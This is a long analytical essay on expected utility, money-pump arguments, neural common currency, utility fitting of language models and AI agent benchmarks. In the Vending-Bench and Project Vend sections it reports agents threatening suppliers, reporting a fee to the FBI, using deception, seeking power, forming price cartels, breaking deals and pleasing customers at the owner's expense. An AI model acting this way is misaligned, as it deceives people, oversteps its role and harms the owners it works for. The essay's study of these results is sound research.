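Yudkowsky concludes from examples like these that a large family of "coherence theorems" all support expected utility theory. He says an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit the theory must be doing what he calls "visibly shooting yourself in the foot". He therefore considers the theory the obvious default for predicting, at least approximately, how an advanced AI will look to us. He admits in a footnote that his examples are not proofs, only intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist.

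Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. He defines a coherence theorem as a proof that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless its behaviour fits expected utility theory. He reviewed the results people usually cite and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms to a utility function but doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bookmaker can take money from someone with inconsistent probabilities, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences.

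Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is the closest candidate for a proof that an agent without a single scale can be exploited. Yudkowsky describes it as the real argument for expected utility. The theorem links dominated strategies to expected utility, but Thornley notes that it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will come to harm.

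One reader responded with a short proof that an agent with cyclic preferences will lose money in a circle of trades. Thornley accepted the proof but said it established much less than expected utility theory. The reader granted that the proof assumes completeness, since it gives the agent a price for every possible switch. The two largely agreed on the mathematics, but the reader thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, because people often leave out a theorem's assumptions when they describe it in plain English.

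Economists had already questioned how much money pumps can prove. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) show that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. In *Small amendment arguments*, a study of the small improvement test and its variants, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) argue that unranked options need not prevent rational choice.

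### Would an AGI avoid exploitation?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the whole argument from money pumps to AGI. He divides it into three premises and rejects all of them as stated:

- A trader can exploit any agent that violates one of the four axioms.
- An AGI will not be open to this kind of exploitation.
- Knowing that an AGI acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

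The first premise requires a separate pump for each axiom. The owner with the 1% limit violates independence because she prefers Route A as a fallback while the doctor may still fly, but prefers Route B once he stays at home. If her fallback is Route B, a trader can charge her $10 to change it to Route A. If the doctor then doesn't fly, the trader can charge her another $10 to change it back. She loses $10 or $20 for nothing, though she could avoid this simple version by looking ahead. Yudkowsky uses the same kind of pump against people with Allais's preferences.

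According to Bales, continuity is the weak point because nobody has found a true money pump against agents that violate it. Such an agent may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 0.01% risk or any smaller risk. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so the loss isn't guaranteed. Bales suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption or using a theory that doesn't require it.

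Completeness is more disputed. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AGI behaves, but he doesn't argue for this in detail. Thornley thinks it fails, and adds that Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms all assume completeness, so an agent that escapes the completeness pump may escape the others too. The two views are closer than they look, because an agent can leave options unranked in its own judgement and still trade at a consistent rate.

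People defend the second premise by arguing that competition will push developers to put enormous effort into making AGI competent, and that exploitable agents are less competent. Bales replies that companies also face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. He admits this is only suggestive. To exploit a board, a trader would have to know the directors' preferences and control the options they vote on, and most money pumps require the same knowledge and control. Anyone determined to take advantage of an AGI could instead lie to it, threaten it or use better knowledge of the stock market to profit from it.

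Avoiding every possible money pump also has drawbacks. Checking all of an agent's preferences for consistency can take more computation than is feasible, and developers could use the same effort to improve the agent in other ways. An AGI with cyclic preferences might not want a consistent successor. If it prefers C to A and the successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to get what the AGI considers the worse option. Bales concludes that competition will push AGI towards expected utility theory without necessarily bringing it very close, and that the push will be strongest in common situations and where exploitation is a real risk. Yudkowsky also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but thinks that humans might be unable to spot a powerful AI's remaining mistakes.

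Bales rejects the third premise because a utility function can be found to fit any behaviour, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's truck-destroying rule illustrates. An agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple need not have the cyclic preferences it seems to have. It might like bananas best at the first step, carrots at the second and apples at the third.

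This is also a problem for the money-pump arguments. The delivery agent that lost $100 could claim to value Route A more after trying a booking on Route B, in which case it lost nothing it cared about. Gustafsson rules out this defence by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That may be enough for a theory of rationality, but to predict an AGI's behaviour we would need to know what it actually cares about. Bales suggests looking for evidence in current training methods, or assuming that the AGI's utility function will be fairly simple. He also suspects that we may learn more from finding out which goals an AGI is likely to have than from finding out that it maximises expected utility.

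## Whether people and present AI systems use one scale

Arguments about exploitation concern how an agent should choose, or how a future one might. Researchers have also tried to measure whether existing agents have a single scale, by scanning people's brains while they considered different goods and by fitting utilities to the choices of language models.

### A common currency in the brain

One view in neuroeconomics, the study of how the brain makes choices, is that people choose between food, money and safety by placing each option on a single mental scale of value and choosing the one with the highest value. A 2012 review by the neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher is one of the best-known statements of this view. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defends it as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. The von Neumann–Morgenstern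 theorem requires only that an agent choose as if it had utilities, but this view requires value to be a quantity in the brain that helps cause the choice.

Much of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. Researchers show people goods and look for brain regions where activity tracks their value. The clearest examples are the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the lower forehead. Both respond more strongly to goods with a higher expected value, including food, money, attractive faces, consumer products and moral outcomes. Their activity also predicts which goods people choose and the rates at which they trade one for another. Walasek and Brown, who reject the idea of a common currency, accept that the same regions respond to rewards as different as smells and natural scenes.

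This overlap is consistent with a common currency but doesn't prove one. The regions might be registering not how good something is but its saliency, which is how much it matters or grabs attention. A large prize is both good and attention-grabbing, so an experiment that uses only rewards can't easily separate value from saliency. Including a painful shock can separate them, because a shock is bad but hard to ignore. According to *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, the strongest evidence came from two studies that used activity patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to predict value or preferences across different kinds of goods, but both used only rewards.

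Scans also can't show that a signal causes a choice. To test this, researchers have interfered with the orbitofrontal cortex, an overlapping region whose activity also tracks value. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments that linked the values encoded there to choices. But the main finding of *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* is that switching off the middle part of the region did not affect choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of such interventions as conflicting and notes that several other regions also represent value. If the brain has several value signals, they may not always agree.

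Sripada also gives an argument that doesn't depend on brain scans. Ten kinds of goods form 45 pairs, so a brain without a common scale would need 45 exchange rates and would have to revise nine of them whenever one good became less useful. With a common scale, it would need only ten values and would have to revise just one. This is a good reason to expect something like a common scale, though the brain may have evolved a less uniform system.

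### Learning with one number, choosing without it

The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue that a brain can learn to choose well without calculating values. According to Sripada, their main example is a family of learning methods called policy gradients. An agent that uses one keeps a probability for each action, raises it after good results and lowers it after bad ones. In rock-paper-scissors, it can learn to play each move a third of the time. Those probabilities guide its choices, but nobody could work out from them how much each move is worth.

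Sripada replies that the agent still needs a common currency while it learns, because each adjustment depends on the total reward that followed an action, summed across food, safety and whatever else the agent seeks. Sripada gives a similar answer to critics who point to heuristics or to the brain's many separate decision systems. A person may use a common currency to choose between rules or systems, even if the one they choose never calculates the value of an option.

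These replies support a weaker claim than the original. A driver who has learned from experience to take Route B may not have a value for either road in mind when someone asks about a third. She would have used a single scale to form the habit, but she couldn't use it to weigh a new option.

### A preference reversal

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets like this one:

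| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Many people chose the safer bet but asked for more money to sell the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants later put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. If each bet had one fixed value to a person, that person would put the higher price on the bet they chose. A common explanation is that naming a price makes people focus on the amounts of money, while choosing makes them focus on the chance of winning.

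A shared signal in the brain is compatible with this behaviour. The same region could respond more to the safer bet when a person is choosing and more to the riskier one when she is naming a price. Scans would show activity that follows value in both tasks, but the order of the bets would differ between them. Evidence for a stable scale would have to show that the weights stay the same when the task changes.

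In Sripada's account, a common currency is a mechanism the brain uses to compare options, and it can produce inconsistent choices. The utilities of economic theory, by contrast, represent preferences that are already consistent. The delivery agent's owner might therefore compare roads on a single scale and still have a w of 200 when she picks a route and 400 when she prices a better cold box.

### Fitting utilities to language models

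Researchers can ask a language model far more questions than they can ask a person. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 500 outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Each question described two outcomes and told the model to answer only "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. The researchers asked each question in both orders and usually repeated it ten times, which gave them a probability for each choice. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the most informative ones.

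They then fitted what is called a Thurstonian model. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), because the model's answers vary. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance on the scale into a probability. If two outcomes are 1 point apart and the square root is also 1, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. If the outcomes are equal, it should choose each half the time.

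More capable models fitted this description better. Their utilities predicted more of the choices that the researchers had held back, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of randomly selected triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. The utilities of gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

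The low rate of cycles is partly due to the questions. A triple that contains an asteroid strike, a kayak and $10 is easy to rank consistently. Cycles are more likely among outcomes that are close in value or hard to compare, and a random sample of such varied outcomes contains relatively few triples of that kind.

### From utilities to rates of exchange

To find rates of exchange, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good and fitted a curve:

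utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b

The logarithm means that going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 20. The numbers a and b differ between goods. The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of the quantities that give equal utility.

Suppose a language model's choices give a = 0.5 and b = 1 for vaccine loads saved, and a = 0.6 and b = −2.18 for hours saved. One load then has a utility of 1, and so do 200 hours, so w is 200. Ten loads have a utility of about 2.15, the same as about 1,365 hours, or 137 per load. The fit gives every pair of goods a rate, but the rate may depend on the quantities.

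Using this method, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. They also found that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that a model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

The method can turn a slight bias into a large rate. If two countries' curves have the same a, the rate between them is e raised to the power g/a, where g is the gap between their values of b. When a is 0.5, a gap of 1.15 produces a rate of 10 to 1. When a is 0.1, meaning that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices, a gap of 0.23 is enough. A rate of 10 to 1 may therefore mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that it slightly favours one and its choices depend little on the number of people saved.

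*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers from a language model's choices how much money it would pay for a desirable feature. The choices fitted a standard economic model and gave interpretable prices. But the prices differed between language models, and changing the information about the user in the prompt could shift them a great deal.

### Adding a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used GPT-4o to repeat the comparison of countries but changed the possible answers. On a four-point scale that required the model to favour one side, it valued lives in some of the 11 countries more than in others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair of countries.

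They found other effects of presentation in five leading models. In an opinion survey, reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries in people's answers. In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking them to rate each letter separately instead significantly changed their apparent preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. Similarly, people's preferences between bets depend on whether they choose between the bets or put a price on each.

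Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They translated the questions, reworded them, buried them in long software logs and changed the labels, and the rankings stayed much the same. The two sets of results are compatible, because these checks still required the model to pick one of the two outcomes, and the ranking seems fairly stable when the model has to choose.

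That ranking may still matter in practice, because an AI agent with one rescue team and two disasters can't answer "No preference", and a slight lean towards one country could decide who gets help. The forced choices are evidence about that lean, but much weaker evidence that the model values some lives ten times as much as others.

### One ordering or several

Utility models usually treat an inconsistent answer as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven language models that anyone can download. The language models compared 50 items in each of four sets: people a runaway car might kill, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

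Under the rule they test, a model that picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Choices based on a single ranking follow this rule when the noise has the same spread for every item. The models broke it more often than chance could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the questions fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

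The test doesn't fully rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because that model lets the spread differ between outcomes. Unequal spreads can break the 70% rule, but they can't produce a genuine cycle like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average is always chosen more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. Together, these rankings can produce a cycle, just as location, rent and size did for the three apartments. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. The table gives the effective number of rankings for some of the models. A value of 1 means one ranking was enough.

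| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

The last column is a reason not to equate rankings with values. City populations have a correct order, so if it takes two rankings to describe GPT-OSS 20B's choices there, they are more likely to be two ways of guessing than two sets of values. A mixture of rankings also can't explain all the inconsistency. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas, yet those choices were more inconsistent than one noisy ranking allows. Chawla and colleagues mention other possible causes, including comparisons along several dimensions at once.

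If they are right about the mixture, an average w could mislead the owner of a delivery agent. An agent that uses a w of 100 on half its trips and 500 on the other half averages 300, which favours Route B, but it would take Route A on half its trips.

### From answers to actions

A model's stated preference between outcomes has no consequences for the model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) partly addresses this by making models carry out the tasks they choose. It tested twenty models from ten providers and found varied preferences between tasks, some shared across models. The models still had to choose one task from each pair.

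Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, that predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low on that model's own scale. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the prize.

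| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance and wasn't significant for any model on any task. The other results show that the models could have written better or worse, and that the judges would have noticed. A harmful prize made the models' work worse, so they weren't simply ignoring the prize.

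So a scale that predicts a model's answers very well may have no effect on how hard the model works. The scale could still be relevant to other behaviour. A person may prefer one charity to another without writing a better essay for it, and the prizes were imaginary. For an agent that chooses between routes, a closer test would be to compare the rates it gives when asked with the rates implied by the routes it takes.

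### What a forced choice leaves out

All the fitted scales come from questions that require the model to choose one of two options, so they assume completeness, meaning that the model can compare any two options. An agent that finds two options equally good must answer "A" or "B", and so must an agent that can't compare them. If both pick at random, their answers look the same.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's preferences might have gaps, but their measure can't detect them. They treat a model's preferences as more complete when it chooses between outcomes more confidently. But completeness allows indifference, so an agent that is indifferent between many outcomes can have complete preferences and show no confidence when choosing between them. They also noticed that models sometimes keep answering "A" whichever outcome is listed first. They interpret this as indifference,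 and show that counting such cases as 50–50 makes the utilities fit better. However, a model that couldn't rank the outcomes might also keep answering "A", and counting its answers as 50–50 would improve the fit for the same reason.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines a "completeness index" as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. A model that picked at random from the menu would score 100%. The index therefore measures how well a model follows instructions and doesn't measure gaps in its preferences.

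The data used in training has the same limitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who compare two AI answers generally have to prefer one and can't call the answers incomparable. A rater with gaps in her preferences may then make inconsistent choices and look irrational, although she would have been consistent if allowed to decline the comparison.

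Allowing a model to decline may not be enough. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models had to judge from a list of preferences which of two bundles was better. The list didn't always determine the answer. For example, knowing that an owner ranks safety above speed and speed above cost isn't enough to tell whether she would give up some safety for gains in both speed and cost. The correct answer in such cases was "can't decide", but the two models in a follow-up test almost never gave it, even when the researchers rewrote the list in ordinary language. Both models correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. Their usual mistake was to decide by the top-ranked item alone.

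These models were reasoning about preferences given in the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether their own preferences have gaps. It still matters to anyone who gives an agent incomplete instructions, because the agent may fill a gap with an absolute priority that the person never stated and act on it without telling them.

### A small improvement test for language models

The small improvement test can provide information that a single forced choice does not. A researcher would first find two options that a model chooses about equally often, averaged over both orders of presentation. She would then make one option gradually worse and record how the choices change.

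In the vaccine case, she could raise the cost of Route B. The table shows the share of trips on which each of three agents would take Route A. The first agent has a w of 263, and its comparisons include noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The second considers every w from 100 to 500 reasonable and tosses a coin unless all of these values favour the same route. The third draws a new w from that range for each trip.

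| Extra cost of Route B | One noisy w | Coin toss unless every w agrees | New w for each trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| $50 | 69% | 50% | 47% |
| $100 | 84% | 50% | 54% |
| $200 | 98% | 50% | 67% |
| $500 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the agent with gaps in its preferences stays at 50% and then switches. The agent that draws a new w changes gradually, and a single scale with much more noise would look similar, so a slow rise wouldn't distinguish the two. A flat stretch could also mean that the model overlooked the extra cost. To check, the researcher can offer Route B at both prices and see whether the model always takes the cheaper one.

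A simpler version would follow up the result about countries. GPT-4o answered "No preference" between equal numbers of lives in different countries, which Khan and colleagues take to mean that it values them equally. If so, it should prefer saving 11 people in one country to saving 10 in another. If it still answered "No preference", equal value could not be the explanation. The answers could also show whether it treats the options as equally good or as impossible to compare, as the apartment experiments did for people.

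No published study appears to have run the full test on a language model. The closest is *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which gave 16 models outcomes in several grades of intensity. The grades predicted the models' choices well, with an average score of 91.8%, where 100% is perfect and chance would give 66.4%. But most models didn't rank the grades in a fully consistent order. One of the best, a reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6, did so 80.1% of the time. If a model can't reliably recognise the better version of one option, a small improvement test can't determine whether the improvement settles the model's choice between two options.

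Wang doubts that any test of behaviour can clearly distinguish gaps in preferences from uncertainty. A researcher can make them easier to distinguish by stating every relevant fact in the prompt, as the vaccine table does, so that only w remains uncertain.

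## How AI agents handle open-ended choices, and what this means for forecasts

A language model asked to pick A or B is given the options and the facts. An agent at work has to find the options itself, discover which facts matter and deal with the results of its earlier choices. Researchers have tested this by giving AI agents shops to run and games to play without instructions. Forecasters care more about research, where an agent may also have to decide which questions are worth asking.

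### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the startup Andon Labs, is one of the best-known shop tests. It puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine with $500 in cash and a fee of $2 a day. The agent has to find wholesalers with a search engine, order from them by email, set prices, keep the machine stocked and collect the cash. Sales depend on prices, weather, month, day of the week and the variety of the stock, and the agent has to learn what sells from its own results.

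Each step is easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of its history, plus any notes it looks up. Its score is its final net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at the wholesale price. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task ran the machine for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run |
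|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made much more than the person on average, and it detected that sales rose on certain days, which the person missed. But in at least one of its runs it sold nothing. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, but they played only once, which isn't enough to confirm that.

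Most of the failures began when the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again later. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported the fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent repeated threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In another run, Sonnet blamed its poor sales on the machine's location and looked into permits for a new site.

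These agents had a suitable goal, but they relied on a false belief about the state of the shop instead of checking it. For the delivery agent, the equivalent would be a wrong figure for the chance of losing the load, rather than a wrong w.

Limited memory doesn't explain the failures well. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and across the models, the day the memory filled up was almost unrelated to the day sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it a larger memory. Removing the daily fee didn't increase its sales, because it often waited for the next day.

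In its best run, Sonnet followed a simple routine throughout. Each day it checked its balance, recorded the day's results, and ordered more stock if the machine was running low. This rule of thumb didn't account for goods already in storage, so Sonnet kept buying products it didn't need. It still did better than o3-mini, which sometimes stopped ordering for long periods.

### What a money score leaves out

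The overstocked run had the highest net worth but not the most cash. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash, and it was a different run. Even in a business this simple, which run is best depends on whether one chooses to measure success by net worth or by cash.

The second version of the test counts only cash. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year in which some suppliers are hostile, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. In July 2026, TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 led the ranking with an average final balance of $11,182 over five runs. That is about 18% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make. Because this is an estimate of what is possible rather than a score that a person achieved, it is a much harder standard than the $844 in the first test.

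The balance also doesn't show how the agent made its money. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three earlier Claude models used deception and sought power to win. Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less often, and Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking. The model also made less money, but better conduct may not have been the reason, because it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate test.

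In a competitive version, agents run rival vending machines and can email, trade with and pay each other. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in a July 2026 round. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

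Suppose one agent ends the year with $11,000 after breaking 100 promises, and another ends it with $8,000 after breaking none. Vending-Bench 2 would rank the first agent higher. An owner who would pay more than $30 to avoid each broken promise would prefer the second, and an owner who couldn't put a price on a promise might have no preference. The test cannot show how an agent would weigh promises against money, because its rules count only dollars.

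Other shop tests share this limit. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several, covering online stores and a supermarket, and notes that they mainly score cumulative economic results. Researchers can learn little from a final balance about why an agent succeeded, so some now trace gains and losses to particular actions or score different parts of the business separately. Separate scores can show, for example, whether an agent is better at pricing than at ordering, but anyone who wants to rank the agents still has to weigh those scores against each other.

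### Shops with real customers

Customers in the first Vending-Bench only decide how much to buy. Real customers also bargain, complain and ask for favours, so a shopkeeper has to weigh their goodwill against the day's takings.

In Project Vend, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the agent had ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. The agent also sold metal cubes at a loss and gave Anthropic's employees a discount, even though they were nearly all of its customers.

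Andon Labs saw the same weakness in other shops. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the company's agents used tools well but had poor general judgement and regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One agent sold credits for its happy-hour prices, which amounted to borrowing from customers on terrible terms. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff often stepped in to help.

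A later trial in a newspaper's offices went no better. According to Futurism, one agent ran a kiosk with $1,000 while another acted as chief executive. The business bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

An agent that gives too many discounts may have misjudged how much they cost, or it may put too much weight on pleasing the person it is talking to. Chatbot training rewards helpful answers, so the second explanation is plausible, but the losses alone don't show which is correct. Telling the agent exactly what each discount costs would help. If it then stops giving discounts, it had misjudged the cost. If it continues, it is probably giving up more profit for approval than its owner would accept.

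Anthropic's second phase gives some support to the first explanation. The company reported that one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to follow a procedure of checking costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. It also gave the agent newer models and better tools, so the procedure was only part of the improvement.

### Games without instructions

Unlike a shopkeeper, who knows the aim of the business, an agent in ARC-AGI-3 gets no instructions. In this set of two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the agent has to work out the rules, including how to win, by trying things. The score depends on how efficiently it learns, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that it solved half the games.

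When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the July scores in the table, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September score of 62.7%.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | $25,100 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | $20,700 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | $26,000 |

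Part of an agent's score depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled in the company's own tests when it changed the harness. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it, and the other condensed its history when that grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

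GPT-6 Astra's score also rose when ARC Prize used a different harness. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's history. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same harness. The gap suggests that deciding which history to keep was a large part of the remaining difficulty. The delivery agent faces the same problem when it decides which facts about the road and the clinic to include in its description of the situation.

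The human score of 100% means that some people could solve each game, though an individual player might still fail several of them. According to a passage from the technical report, copied on Elektrine, ten people tried each game, and at least two of them had to complete every level at the first attempt. Six or more people solved many of the games.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% took about six months, which should count heavily against any forecast based on the assumption that agents couldn't learn unfamiliar rules. The games also require agents to learn how a new environment responds, which any generally competent agent must do according to Richens and colleagues' theorem. But each game has a correct way to win, even if the agent has to discover it, and no player has to decide whether winning is worth the harm to somebody else. Mistakes in a game also do little harm, so an agent can try a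 move to see what happens, whereas a delivery agent that experimented with its routes would lose vaccines.

EconoTimes still reported Astra's two scores at the end of October. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models, and press reports of the launches focused on tests of professional work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. The top score in July was 26.2%.

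Another of these tests, AA-AnalystAgent, is closer to the problem of working out what matters. A model is given real spreadsheets and reports and has to decide which figures to use, for instance to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. The model has to find the relevant facts itself, but someone else has chosen the question, which has a right answer.

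### Which questions are worth asking

Research often has neither. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that people still had an advantage "for now" in research taste and judgement, such as choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and knowing when an approach is a dead end.

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The share may have risen fastest where the work needed the least judgement, so doubling it could be much harder than reaching 26%.

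OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. An intervention could be anything from supplying a password to changing the direction of the work, and only the second kind provides much evidence about the agents' judgement.

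Kirgis and co-authors ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

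| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Successful 4–8 hour tasks that needed a person to intervene | More than half | OpenAI |
| Research projects accepted by the original authors | 0 of 2 | Kirgis and co-authors |

The independent result is the least favourable to AI, but it comes from only two projects. If authors accepted half of such work, they would still reject both projects a quarter of the time. The original authors may also have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. It would help to know how often they would reject other human researchers' work on the same questions.

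The three kinds of judgement in Anthropic's list are difficult in different ways. Whether to trust a result is mainly a question of probability, and later experiments can show whether the judgement was right. Recognising a dead end depends on the chance of success and the time and resources needed to continue, so an agent can learn from the outcomes of many past projects. Choosing which problems matter also depends on values, which experiments cannot supply.

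But the results of much AI research can be measured on something close to a single scale. Suppose a company can afford only one of two experiments. The first has a 50% chance of cutting the cost of training by 4%, and the second has a 10% chance of cutting it by 30%. The expected savings are 2% and 3%, so a company that cares only about average savings should run the second. To make this choice, an agent needs good estimates of those chances, but it doesn't need a way to compare unlike goods. It would need one if the second experiment were meant to make the model safer instead of cheaper to train. AI companies could therefore automate much of the work of making models more capable before they have an agent that can judge how much safety is worth.

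### McCay's "superishintelligence"

The legal scholar Allan McCay thinks incommensurability, which he describes as the problem of choosing between "apples and oranges", could limit how well AI does some kinds of mental work. His main example is law, where a decision may set justice against efficiency, or rights against risk. He expects this to slow full automation but not stop it.

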